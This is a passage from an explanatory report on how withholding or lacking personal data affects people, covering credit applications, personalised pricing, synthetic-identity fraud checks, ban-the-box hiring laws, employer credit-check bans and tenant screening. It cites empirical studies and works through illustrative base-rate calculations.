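| Second | +8.5 | −2.1 | −2.3 |
| Third | +11.7 | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Worst | +3.8 | −0.6 | unclear |

Applicants who shared their data got better terms and, in the top three credit score groups, also defaulted less. This is what we would expect if, among applicants who look alike to the lender, the safer ones choose to share. Across groups, however, applicants with the worst credit scores were about 30% more likely to share than those with the best. Nam suggests that they had more to gain because credit scores predicted default less accurately for them and they were more likely to be rejected.

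People who share their data may have better bank statements than people who refuse, so the differences in the table don't measure what refusers lost by refusing. Some applicants applied twice on the same day, first without sharing their data and then with it, and sharing raised their approval rate by 3.5 to 9.3 percentage points. That comparison holds the person constant, but it covers only people who decided their data was worth sharing.

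Nam found a modest penalty for applicants who didn't share their data, whose chances of approval fell because others shared theirs. A small effect makes sense when so few people share. In the second group, sharers' default rate was 2.3 percentage points lower than non-sharers', so if 8% of borrowers shared, the non-sharers' rate would be less than 0.2 points above the group's average. If 90% shared, it would be about 2 points above.

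A growing penalty would fall more heavily on women and older people. Women were about 5% less likely to share their data than men, and a 48-year-old was about 25% less likely than a 38-year-old. Nam links this to earlier evidence that both groups worry more about privacy, a concern that has no obvious connection to whether they repay.

### Sharing part of a record

Companies can also use personal data to work out how much a customer is willing to pay. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2023) find that whether customers can benefit from controlling such data depends on whether they can share just part of it.

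In a simple model, a seller has no competitors and no production costs, and customers value its product at anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally common. If the seller knows nothing about individuals, its best price is $50. If customers can share all their data or none, as with a switch that turns tracking on or off, the seller charges those who share exactly what the product is worth to them, so they gain nothing from buying it. Those who withhold their data face a price of at least $50, which may reach $100 if the seller assumes they value the product highly.

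Partial disclosure works better. Suppose customers who value the product at less than $50 can prove that and nothing more, perhaps with a student card. The seller's best price for them is $25, so those who value it at $25 to $50 now buy it. Everyone else still pays $50. If customers can prove that they belong to ever narrower groups ($25 to $50, $12.50 to $25 and so on), the average customer's gain rises from $12.50 to $16.67, the seller's average profit rises from $25 to $33.33, and no customer is worse off.

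These groups are stable because the seller charges each one the lowest amount that any member is willing to pay. The customer willing to pay the least would get the same price alone, so has no reason to reveal more. An insurer, by contrast, charges a group its average cost, so the safest member can always save money by proving more about themselves. A driver who shares only their mileage may therefore get a better price for a while, but still faces pressure to share the rest of their data.

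Ali and colleagues found that when two sellers compete, even an all-or-nothing choice about sharing data could help all customers. In their example, customers who strongly prefer one seller hide their data from it and show it to the other. The less-favoured seller then cuts its price to cost to win them over, which forces the favourite to charge half as much as before. This works only if customers can choose separately for each company, rather than through a single setting that blocks or allows them all.

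### How companies encourage sharing now

The driver-monitoring programme that Jin and Vasserman studied ended after a few months, but by 2021 insurers that had used short-term monitoring were offering continuous monitoring, according to Carrier Management (2021). Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* reports that many insurers push customers to sign up, with discounts of as much as 30% or 40% for drivers they consider safe and none for those they consider risky.

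A 40% discount does not necessarily mean a large penalty for refusing. If continuous tracking keeps people driving more carefully, an insurer can pay for part of the discount with the money it saves on claims, instead of raising the standard price. Only the insurer's claims and pricing data would show how it had funded the discount.

Lenders have a similar reason to encourage sharing, because the cash-flow lending that Barr promoted in September 2026 usually depends on it. Applicants who refuse may lose time instead of money. *Consumer Finance*, a page by the payments company Worldline, describes lenders that let applicants choose between open banking, which takes less than 5 minutes, and uploading documents and answering questions, which takes 25 to 35 minutes. Applicants who choose the slower route may pay the same interest rate, so this penalty would not show up in a study of interest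 rates.

Refusing to share data does not always stop a company from getting it. Hill (2024), a technology reporter, found that privacy-minded drivers had been reluctant to join tracking programmes, but that insurers could obtain people's driving scores from other sources.

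## Thin identities in fraud detection and identity checks

A lender has to establish that an applicant exists before it can judge whether they will repay. It compares the name, date of birth, address and government ID number on the form with other records. If it finds too few matches, the applicant may be a real person who recently arrived in the country, or a criminal may have invented the identity.

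Synthetic identity fraud means fabricating a person from a mixture of personal details to deceive someone for gain. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* separates primary details, such as a name or Social Security number, from supplemental ones, such as an email address or phone number. Supplemental details can support an identity but cannot establish it. A fraudster might pair a real child's Social Security number with an invented name and date of birth. Children rarely look at their credit records, so the theft can go unnoticed for years.

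The credit system helps make the invented person look real. According to the Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019), the fraudster first applies for credit in the new name. The lender's inquiry leads a credit bureau to open a file, which exists even if the lender refuses the application. The fraudster keeps applying until someone accepts, then makes small purchases and repays them to earn higher limits. Eventually the fraudster borrows as much as possible and disappears.

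### Why a newcomer looks like a fake

An honest immigrant's credit record often starts the same way, with a credit application. The Federal Reserve's example of a suspicious applicant is a 40-year-old whose credit file is only six months old, which also describes many people who moved to the United States at 39. The Federal Reserve's *How to Spot a Synthetic* lists the warning signs in the first column below, and the last column adds honest people who would also match them.

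| Warning sign | Why a fake might have it | Honest people who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit file much shorter than the person's age suggests | The fraudster opened it recently | Immigrants, people who have always paid in cash |
| Social Security number issued after 2011 to someone born earlier | Numbers issued since then no longer indicate when or where the holder got them | Anyone who immigrated after 2011 |
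| Email address or phone number less than a year old | The fraudster set it up for the scheme | New arrivals, young adults leaving a family phone plan |
| P.O. box as an address | It makes the fraudster harder to trace | People who move often or are hiding from someone |
| Authorised user on other people's accounts | The fake inherits their good history | Young adults whose parents added them |
| Same address or internet connection as other applicants | One person is running several fakes | Relatives and flatmates |

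Identity checks for government services use similar signals. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, part of a US federal standard, tells companies that verify identities online to check whether a user's internet address is on a blocklist. It also recommends checking how long a phone or email account has existed and taking a device fingerprint, an identifier built from the characteristics of a phone or computer. People who use a VPN or Tor, which replace a user's internet address with a shared one, can fail the blocklist check because of what strangers did from the same address.

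In a 2019 paper, the Federal Reserve warned that judging people only by the length of their credit file could unfairly exclude immigrants and people who used to be poor or in prison. It recommended combining several signs of fraud, but this helps less than it seems to when the signs share a cause. For example, moving to a new country gives an honest person a new phone number, a new address and a short credit file all at once.

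Suppose 3% of applicants are fakes, and three signs each appear in 60% of fakes and 20% of honest applicants. If the signs were independent, an applicant with all three would have a 46% chance of being a fake. But if 5% of honest applicants have all three because they arrived recently, the chance is 12%. A machine-learning model can account for this overlap if its training data include enough recent arrivals confirmed to be honest.

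### What a thin file proves

Even a sign that is much more common among fakes may say little about an individual, because honest people outnumber fakes so heavily. Let p be the share of applicants who are fraudulent, a the share of fraudulent applicants with thin files, and b the share of honest applicants with thin files. Then

chance that a thin-file applicant is a fraud = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

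The table uses invented figures to apply this to 10,000 applicants. It assumes that 3% of them are fraudulent and that 60% of the fraudulent applicants have thin files.

| | If 20% of honest people have thin files | If 2% do |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applicants with thin files | 180 | 180 |
| Honest applicants with thin files | 1,940 | 194 |
| Chance that a thin-file applicant is a fraud | 8% | 48% |

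In the first case, a lender that rejected every thin file would turn away 1,940 honest people to stop 180 frauds. In the second, it would turn away 194 honest people, still more than the number of frauds it stopped. The other 120 frauds would get through in both cases because they have fuller files.

An honest person with a thin file looks almost six times as suspicious in the second case, although nothing about them has changed. As in Dye's model, the few people without records are worse off because everyone else has them, but here the honest people aren't hiding anything. As a rough real-world comparison, 12.5% of US adults had no credit score in 2020. If the same share of honest applicants had thin files, the chance that an applicant with a thin file was committing fraud would be 13%.

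These probabilities are accurate, but a yes-or-no decision can turn a small risk into a complete refusal. If applicants have an 8% risk of fraud, a lender that charged them more to cover that risk would impose a moderate penalty. Rejecting them all treats the 92% who are honest as if they were certain to commit fraud.

### Measured false alarms

Banks face lower fraud rates than the example assumes. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) reports that between 0.85% and 1.5% of online account applications at a large consumer bank were fraudulent, depending on the month. The fraudsters either impersonated a real person or invented one, and the bank refused any application that a model flagged as fraud. Two other studies of account-opening fraud, *FairGBM* (2022) and *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), report that banks want to block no more than 5% of honest applicants.

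Even if a bank stays within that limit and blocks no more than 5% of honest applicants, most of the people it blocks could be honest. If 1% of applicants are frauds, 10,000 applicants include 100 frauds and 9,900 honest people, of whom the bank may block 495. If it blocked all 495 and caught every fraud, 83% of the people it blocked would be honest. If it caught half the frauds, the figure would be 91%. The 5% is a ceiling, not a measured error rate, so a particular bank may block a smaller share of honest applicants.

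The limit exists mainly because blocked customers may go elsewhere. The bank bears the cost of a fraud, while a false alarm mostly harms the honest person who cannot open an account. People with the least history do not always face the most false alarms. According to *FiFAR* (2023), models trained on the public version of the bank data raise more false alarms about people aged 50 and over, who have had the most time to build up records.

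The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs each tax return through filters that look for identity theft, and generally holds the refund on any return the filters select. *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that 52% of the returns selected in the 2024 processing year were legitimate, compared with an average of 59% for 2018 to 2022.

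In calendar year 2024, the filters flagged 4.4 million returns, of which 2.4 million, slightly more than half, were legitimate. By late December the IRS had confirmed 185,000 as identity theft, and most of the remaining cases were still unresolved. The legitimate returns flagged were only 1.4% of all returns filed, so an honest taxpayer was unlikely to be flagged.

For most of these taxpayers, the penalty was a delay. The IRS cleared some returns without contacting the filer and asked other filers to prove their identity. Once they had, it processed their returns within 13 days on average, though TIGTA did not measure how long filers took to prove their identity. The IRS points out that tax identity theft can be far worse for taxpayers, since victims currently wait about 18 months for it to resolve their cases.

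An honest person who cannot complete the check faces more serious consequences. The IRS removes the return from processing and places an identity-theft marker on the account, just as it does when a taxpayer confirms that a return was fraudulent. If the IRS later used those markers to improve its filters, it could treat people who had merely failed to prove who they were as cases of theft.

According to TIGTA, the IRS also widened some of its filters by no longer excluding returns with a certain characteristic, which is redacted in the published audit. Selections of these returns then rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. About 114,000 of the 185,000 extra returns were therefore legitimate. The change also caught around 71,000 more returns that the IRS had not found to be legitimate, so it may still have been worthwhile.

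The audit doesn't show how many of the flagged taxpayers had thin identities. In one respect, missing records made the filters more lenient. Pension providers have until 31 March to report their payments, so in 2024 the IRS had no matching form for 15 million of the 20 million returns that reported pension income. The IRS couldn't check those claims before paying refunds.

Lenders often can't measure their false alarms, because they never find out whether a suspected fake was real. The credit bureau TransUnion found that lenders wrote off fewer than 30% of accounts that probably belonged to synthetic identities. In its 2019 paper, the Federal Reserve interprets the rest as fakes behaving well for the time being. Some could equally have been real customers who resembled fakes and paid their bills.

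### Checking documents instead

A lender can ask people with thin files for more proof instead of rejecting them. A common method is to have the applicant photograph an identity card and take a selfie, and software compares the two faces. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial systems on 3,991 people, who used their own phones. Four systems wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of genuine users, and the fifth rejected 53.1%.

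If the 1,940 honest people with thin files in the earlier example took this test once, the best system would reject about 204 and the worst about 1,030. The real numbers could be higher, because the study left out participants who gave up partway through. One system also rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than its overall error rate would predict. For these people, the second check could add to a disadvantage the first created.

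Document checks also have to reject fakes, but the study did not test this. The US Department of Homeland Security tested how well seven systems accepted genuine identity documents and rejected fraudulent ones. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that four rejected too many genuine documents to meet the department's minimum standard and five accepted too many fraudulent ones. The worst rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones.

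The most lenient system rejected 0.6% of genuine documents and accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. With the same error rates on the thin-file applicants in the example, it would turn away about 12 honest people and let through about 25 of the 180 frauds, not counting errors from the selfie comparison. That would be far better for honest applicants than rejecting them all, and it would still stop most of the frauds.

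NIST's rules require companies to give applicants a way to challenge a failed fraud check, and recommend offering help from a trained person to those who fail an automated check. Companies must monitor how well their fraud checks work, but the rules on those checks set no limit on false alarms.

### What AI-made identities change

Generative AI makes fake identities cheaper to produce and easier to support with evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats* says that the technology can create convincing birth certificates, payslips, bank statements and utility bills. The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* adds that criminals can use it to pass facial checks, apply to many institutions at once and run realistic transactions through the accounts they open.

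These abilities have opposite effects on how suspicious a thin file looks. More fakes among the applicants would make every applicant more suspect, including those with thin files. But if AI also gives most fakes a fuller history, a thin file becomes weaker evidence of fraud. The table shows both effects, again with invented figures.

| Share of applicants who are fakes | Share of fakes with thin files | Chance of fraud if 20% of honest people have thin files | Chance of fraud if 2% do |
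|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60% | 8% | 48% |
| 6% | 60% | 16% | 66% |
| 6% | 20% | 6% | 39% |

In the last row, if 20% of honest people have a thin file, an applicant with one has the same 6% chance of being a fraud as everyone else. If only 2% do, a thin file still looks like strong evidence of fraud, but rejecting everyone who has one would stop just 120 of the 600 fakes among 10,000 applicants and turn away 188 honest people. A lender that kept its old rule could catch mainly the people who had not used AI to improve their files.

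The available loss figures can't show which row is closest to reality. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) cites an estimate by FiVerity, an anti-fraud company, that losses passed $35 billion in 2023. Another firm had earlier estimated that US lenders lost $6 billion in 2016. The estimates may differ partly because they define the fraud differently, and lenders often record these losses as ordinary bad debts. The Federal Reserve also repeats an outside report's finding that synthetic identity fraud rose eightfold worldwide in 2025, but that increase doesn't show what share of applicants are fake.

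Not all experts think synthetic identity fraud is out of control. Payments Dive quotes Timoney, a fraud specialist at the Boston Fed, as "not overly concerned that synthetic's going to run away". Banks are using AI too, to find inconsistencies in applications and signs of manipulation in documents, though some of those inconsistencies will come from real people with complicated lives.

### Freezes, deletion and blocked trackers

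People can also make their own identities thinner by protecting their privacy. The best-documented example is the credit freeze. Kiplinger's *Did You Freeze Your Credit?* explains that HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, used Experian credit reports to generate questions that applicants answered to prove their identity. If an applicant's report was frozen, the site couldn't generate the questions.

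KFF Health News reported in December 2017 on an applicant who was "so frustrated with how cumbersome the whole process was" that he gave up and looked for insurance through his company instead. A health department spokeswoman said people did not need to lift a credit freeze and could generally upload or mail documents. But Experian tells people with frozen files that they must unfreeze them to pass the online check. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Your Credit Freeze Can Block Your Medicare Application* described a similar obstacle to opening the online Social Security account that Medicare applicants then needed.

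These systems relied on a single source of proof and had a slower alternative for people whose proof was unavailable. None of them treated a freeze as a sign of dishonesty. The penalty was time and effort, but people who started close to the enrolment deadline could still lose their insurance.

Deleting data could have broader effects. Data brokers are companies that collect and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. California's Delete Act lets residents send all registered brokers a deletion request through one website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). Brokers have had to check for requests at least every 45 days since 1 August 2026, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here* reports that there are more than 500 registered brokers and that over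 300,000 people, less than 1% of Californians, have signed up.

Data brokers can delete only the records they can match to the person who asked. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that the platform converts a person's details into scrambled codes. Brokers standardise and scramble their own records in the same way, then look for matching codes. A broker that holds only an old email address or a misspelled name may find no match and keep the record. A deletion request could therefore remove the records that confirm someone's current details but leave an outdated one in place.

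When a company doubts an applicant's identity, it may look for outside evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Is the Customer Real or Synthetic?* suggests public records and online profiles, among other sources. An applicant who has removed as much of this as possible has less evidence of who they are, although fraudsters also fabricate social media profiles.

The law reduces the risk by allowing brokers to keep some data. CookieYes, which sells privacy-compliance software, explains that a broker may retain information reasonably needed for security or fraud prevention, but may not reuse it for unrelated purposes such as marketing. The exception protects people from looking fake after deletion, but leaves part of their record in place. Brokers are not required to keep this data, so the result will vary among them. Deletions began too recently to show how often they cause failed checks.

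Blocking trackers can interfere with device fingerprinting in a similar way. A bank that sees an unfamiliar or incomplete fingerprint can't tell whether it comes from a customer who values privacy or a criminal disguising a computer that has already submitted 50 applications. The German furniture shop's customers who blocked tracking paid as reliably as everyone else. This is a reason to be less suspicious of people who block trackers, but it doesn't show how often fraud checks wrongly stop people who use a VPN or Tor.

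### Welfare claimants and adults mistaken for children

Unlike a lender with a thin file, a welfare agency usually has a lot of data about each person, because claimants must hand over detailed records to receive help. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. WIRED and Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and described it in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood and ability in Dutch, and was trained on the results of 12,707 past investigations.

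Weak Dutch raised a person's score, so recent immigrants were again at a disadvantage. However, Rotterdam was penalising them for information it had recorded rather than for missing data, and they could hardly have opted out. The model also had the selective labels problem that lenders face, because the city had no results for people it had never investigated.

Age checks on websites are closer to the thin-file problem. In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to estimate whether ChatGPT users were under 18, based on signals including how long an account had existed and when its owner was active. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI gives the user the restricted version meant for teenagers. An adult with a new account has less history to indicate that they are an adult.

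The base-rate calculation applies here too. Suppose 10% of users are under 18, and the system restricts 95% of them along with 5% of adults. Nearly a third of the restricted users would then be adults. OpenAI may reasonably accept that error rate, because losing some features is less harmful than losing a bank account and adults can reverse the decision. But reversing it requires a selfie or an identity document, so adults who wanted to leave less of a record have to provide more sensitive data to regain full access.

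## Records removed from background checks

Unlike an empty credit file, which usually counts against an applicant, a criminal background check that finds nothing counts in the applicant's favor. To help people with convictions, many US states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, named after the tick box on application forms. These laws stop employers from asking about criminal records until later in the hiring process, often after an interview or a job offer. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) cites a count of 37 states and 150 cities and counties with some version of the policy.

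When a law removes records from every applicant's background check, their absence can't make anyone look suspicious. But employers may guess what the missing records would show from something they can still see, such as race.

### Guessing from what is left

This kind of guessing is statistical discrimination, as when the German furniture shop rated customers by their area. Economists have studied it since the early 1970s, and it doesn't require the employer to dislike the group. By one estimate, 25% of Black Americans and 6% of other Americans have a felony conviction. If the form doesn't ask about convictions, a Black applicant without one can't say so on the form, and an employer who wants to avoid people with convictions may assume there is a 25% chance that the applicant has one.

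Ban-the-box laws only postpone the background check, but even a delay may lead employers to guess who has a criminal record. Rejecting an applicant after the check wastes an interview and perhaps a job offer, so employers have a reason to guess before then.

Employers who simply prefer white applicants would do so whether or not they could see criminal records, so removing the question about records would leave the racial gap roughly unchanged. If the gap widens instead, employers are probably using race to guess who has a record.

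US law forbids employers to use race in this way even if the guess is accurate. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied the same principle to sex, ruling that an employer could not base pension terms on the accurate prediction that women live longer on average. But the rule is hard to enforce, because an applicant who never gets a call rarely learns why.

### Fifteen thousand invented applicants

Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, tested the prediction by sending nearly 15,000 fictitious online applications for entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City, some before each place's law took effect in 2015 and the rest afterwards. They sent the applications in pairs, one from an apparently Black man and one from an apparently white man. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction, whether he had a high school diploma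 or an equivalency certificate, and whether he had been out of work for a year.

Many companies had never asked about convictions, so the laws didn't change their forms. Agan and Starr used these companies as a comparison group. They measured how much the racial gap in callbacks changed at companies that had to drop the question, then subtracted the change at companies that had never asked it. This removes the effect of anything that altered the gap at both kinds of company, such as a shift in the local job market.

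*Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), the published version of the study, reports that white applicants to companies with the box received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards. Agan's slides, *Criminal Records as a Barrier to Employment* (2018), give the underlying callback rates.

| Applicant | Box on the form, conviction | Box on the form, no conviction | Box removed |
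|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.0% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| White | 8.7% | 14.1% | 14.8% |

Callback rates fell by about three percentage points for Black applicants without a conviction and rose by about two for Black applicants with one. White applicants with a conviction gained the most, as their callback rate rose from 8.7% to 14.8%.

These rates also show roughly what employers assumed. After the change, the Black callback rate was 57% of the way down from the rate for a clean record to the rate for a conviction, as if employers thought that 57% of Black applicants had a felony conviction. The white rate was slightly above the old rate for a clean record, as if they thought no white applicant had one. If employers had used the national estimates of felony conviction rates, 25% for Black people and 6% for white people, the callback rates would have been about 12.1% for Black applicants and 13.8%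 for white applicants, making the white rate 14% higher.

This comparison is rough. The national figures cover all ages and both sexes, and convictions are probably more common among young men applying for entry-level jobs. The raw rates also reflect any general change in hiring between the two waves. But the discrepancy is large, and Agan and Starr likewise concluded that employers were probably relying on exaggerated impressions of racial differences in conviction rates.

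If race counts as one of the base features, an accurate guess would match what those features predict, so it would not be an opt-out penalty as defined here. The exaggeration is a penalty, and it lowered Black applicants' callback rate by nearly two percentage points beyond the drop that accurate statistical discrimination would have caused.

Neither the equivalency certificate nor the year out of work significantly affected callbacks, although employers could have taken either as a sign of time in prison.

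### Did fewer people get jobs?

Studies that use invented applicants can measure callbacks but not hiring. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, looked for effects on employment using 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly US government survey. They compared places before and after adopting a ban-the-box policy with places that had not yet adopted one. Among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. For similar Hispanic men it fell by 2.3 points, though the evidence for that was weaker.

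Two findings fitted the theory. Older Black men without degrees, who are less likely to have been in prison recently, became more likely to have a job, which would be surprising if employers were simply prejudiced against Black workers. The losses for young men were also larger when unemployment was high and employers could more easily turn away whole groups.

Later work has made the employment estimate look much less secure. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) corrected errors in how the earlier study had coded the laws. The CPS result barely changed, but the American Community Survey (ACS), which has a much larger sample, now showed no detectable effect. The difference between the two surveys' results was statistically significant.

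Doleac and Hansen preferred the CPS because the ACS changed its employment questions in 2008. They also found a negative effect in the ACS when they used only data from 2008 onwards. Burton and Wasser's corrections weaken that defence. Burton and Wasser could not explain the disagreement between the surveys by who was in each sample or how respondents were weighted, so it remains unclear which survey is right. A real effect of the size found in the CPS should have been easier to detect in the ACS, which is larger.

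Kaestner and Wang extended the CPS analysis to 2019. For young Black men, they found a fall in employment of three to four points up to 2014, similar to the original result, then a rise of two points from 2014 to 2019. Over the whole period the effect was not statistically significant. A stronger job market after 2014 might explain the reversal, but Kaestner and Wang also suggest that the original finding may be spurious. The early fall came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs, and such laws affect too few jobs to plausibly reduce the employment of all young Black men by several points.

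Weak enforcement could also explain why a real change in callbacks produced no clear change in employment. Kaestner and Wang cite a survey of businesses around Minneapolis and St Paul in which 21% were still breaking the law in 2016 by asking about criminal records on their forms.

The callback result still holds despite these disputes, because random assignment of race and convictions rules out most of the problems that affect the surveys. It applies only to two places and to the first stage of hiring. Ban-the-box laws may put young Black men out of work, but the evidence no longer supports saying so with confidence.

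### Did people with records benefit?

Evidence on whether the laws help people with records is also mixed. *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* (Weiss, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reviews two studies that used administrative data. They found that Seattle's law had no effect on the employment of people with records and that Massachusetts's law slightly reduced their earnings. Two other studies found gains, including one by the economist Terry-Ann Craigie, which estimated that public-sector employment of people with records rose by 4% to 18%. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective* reports that Craigie found no sign of racial stereotyping in public employment. Government employers may follow hiring rules more closely than private ones.

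Weiss and colleagues also studied one employer, the University of Texas Medical Branch, which adopted its own policy in September 2014. It removed the question from its form, barred interviewers from asking it, and restricted the use of background checks after a conditional offer. Their data cover 22,946 applications that reached the background check between 2012 and 2018. The policy was associated with little or no change in how often people with convictions received conditional offers, though the rate may have fallen slightly for people convicted of drink-driving.

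The researchers doubt that managers secretly asked about records, because offer rates did not always fall most for the offences managers had disliked most when they could see records. They think managers may have given more weight to personality traits that tend to accompany some offences. If so, managers could have unintentionally inferred part of the missing record from an interview. The study had no comparison group and no data on race, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

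In *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part III* and two earlier posts, the law professor Noah Zatz argues that ban-the-box policies are not to blame for any of this harm, because it comes from employers' racial stereotyping, which is already illegal. This is a good account of who is at fault, but legislators still have to predict what employers will do. If a policy relies on employers to obey discrimination law, someone needs to check that they do.

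### When credit checks disappear

Some employers also check applicants' credit reports. *No More Credit Score* (Clifford and Shoag, 2016) cites industry surveys that put the share at 47%. By then, ten US states had restricted the practice. Many supporters expected the restrictions to help Black applicants, because their credit scores are lower on average.

Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found the opposite. The bans reduced the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by 3 percentage points. They also raised the rate at which Black new hires lost their jobs involuntarily, by 4 points in an earlier version of the paper, which suggests that employers were choosing less well. The researchers argue that the effect of removing information depends not only on which group scores higher, but also on how precise the information is compared with what employers use instead. They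 estimate that interviews and other screening tools were noisier for Black applicants, so those applicants lost more when employers could no longer see credit reports.

The formula from the discussion of thin credit files shows how this works. Suppose two equally large groups are equally reliable on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A credit report measures each person's reliability with a typical error of 10 points. An interview has a typical error of 10 points for group A but 20 for group B, perhaps because the interviewers come from group A. The employer hires the tenth of all applicants who look best. (The numbers are invented.)

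| | Weight on the applicant's own evidence | Share of the group hired |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, interview and credit report | 67% | 11% |
| Group A, interview only | 50% | 15% |
| Group B, interview and credit report | 56% | 9% |
| Group B, interview only | 20% | 5% |

Without the credit report, the employer can't tell the best people in group B from the rest, so nearly all of them look average. Jobs they would have got go to people in group A instead, although neither group's reliability has changed. If group B had a lower average credit score, removing the reports would also help the group, and the net result would depend on which effect was larger.

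Clifford and Shoag found that employment rose among residents of areas with the lowest credit scores, so the bans helped some of the people they were meant for. But employers began asking for more education and experience, which a 21-year-old with a clean but short credit history can't quickly acquire. On balance, outcomes became relatively worse for Black workers, people under 22 and people with mid-to-low credit scores.

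Some employers may also have hired less. *Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans* estimates that job vacancies fell by about 12% relative to trend in the average county after a ban. Vacancies fell only in occupations the bans covered, so an unrelated economic slump is an unlikely cause.

### When employers learn more

If hiding information can hurt people under suspicion, revealing it should sometimes help them. *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment* (Wozniak, 2015) compared US states that passed laws encouraging employers to test for drugs with states that didn't. Black employment in industries that commonly test rose by 7% to 30%, and relative wages rose by 1.4% to 13%, although many people had assumed that testing would reduce Black employment. Black men with little education gained the most.

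Wozniak's explanation is that employers had overestimated drug use among Black applicants, and a negative test corrected the mistake. The working-paper version adds that, without testing, employers seemed to hire white women instead. However, Wozniak told Mic in *New Study Finds Unlikely Beneficiaries of Drug Testing* that Black men's overall employment rate didn't change. They moved into better jobs, since the companies that test tend to be larger and pay more.

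More disclosure doesn't always help a disadvantaged group. A test helps when employers underestimate the group, but it can do harm when they overestimate it or when the test is less accurate for one group. Testing also helped people who passed at the expense of those who failed, and required everyone to give up some privacy.

### Tenants with little credit

Landlords commonly buy reports that combine eviction filings, criminal records and credit history. Sometimes they see only a score or a recommendation, according to *Digital Denials*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. A person can rent for decades and still appear to have little history, because credit files rarely include a full record of rent payments.

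The best-documented dispute concerns SafeRent, a company that scores rental applicants from 200 to 800. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that paid about 69% of the rent. The *Amended Complaint* (2022) in the resulting class action alleges that the landlord refused Louis solely because of the SafeRent score, which included debts unrelated to renting but did not account for the voucher. Louis offered references showing at least 16 years of on-time rent payments. The management company replied that "we do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome". Louis moved into a worse flat that cost $200 a month more.

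Louis had a poor credit history rather than none, so the case is not direct evidence of how landlords treat people without credit. It does show how a score can leave out a good record even when the applicant can provide it. The complaint alleges that SafeRent used some data on rent payments but that the data left out most tenancies. The landlord was free to consider Louis's references, but it let a formula that didn't use them make the decision.

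SafeRent argued that landlords, not the company, made the final decision. The judge allowed the housing discrimination claims to proceed, as ABC News reported in *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. SafeRent then settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the court gave final approval in November 2024.

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) requires SafeRent to pay up to $2.275 million, including lawyers' fees. For five years, SafeRent cannot give landlords a score or a score-based recommendation for an applicant using a voucher, unless an outside body such as the National Fair Housing Alliance has found the score valid for voucher holders. The agreement leaves the underlying records in place, so landlords can still get the report that contains them, as well as an ordinary credit score from another company.

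The agreement also mentions a "no-credit" version of the SafeRent score but doesn't explain whether it is for applicants who have no credit history or for landlords who prefer not to use credit history. A newcomer might get a fair assessment from a model designed for applicants with no credit history, but could do badly on one that merely puts more weight on the remaining data.

NCLC, whose lawyers helped represent the tenants, wants states to go further. *What States Can Do Tenant Screening* (2025) recommends that they bar landlords from considering credit reports and scores, limit them to considering an applicant's current ability to pay, and require an individual assessment of each applicant. This would help people with thin files, because landlords could no longer look for the credit history they lack. But the studies of credit-check bans are a reason for caution. A landlord's individual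 assessment resembles a job interview, and Bartik and Nelson found that kind of evidence to be noisier for Black applicants.

The complaint suggests a narrower alternative, which is to consider unrelated debts only when an applicant has no landlord references. That would have helped Louis, but it would do less for first-time renters, because landlords would still judge them on their credit files. The case for ignoring credit altogether is strongest for voucher holders, because a public agency pays most of their rent whatever their credit history.

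### Software and the hidden record

A hiring model can reproduce the effect of criminal records even when it isn't given them. If a company trains a model on hiring decisions made when recruiters could see whether applicants had ticked the conviction box, the rejections caused by convictions stay in the data even after the company deletes the convictions column. If rejected applicants tended to have gaps in their work history or to live in certain neighbourhoods, the model can learn to give lower scores to everyone with those traits. Ban-the-box laws can also supply new training data, because each offer an employer withdraws after a background check is another example of someone with a disqualifying record.

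Agan and Starr found that human recruiters ignored a one-year gap in employment. A model trained on many thousands of cases could try to predict whether an applicant has a record by combining clues that are each too weak for a recruiter to notice. Clues from the applicant's friends or writing style might strengthen the prediction.

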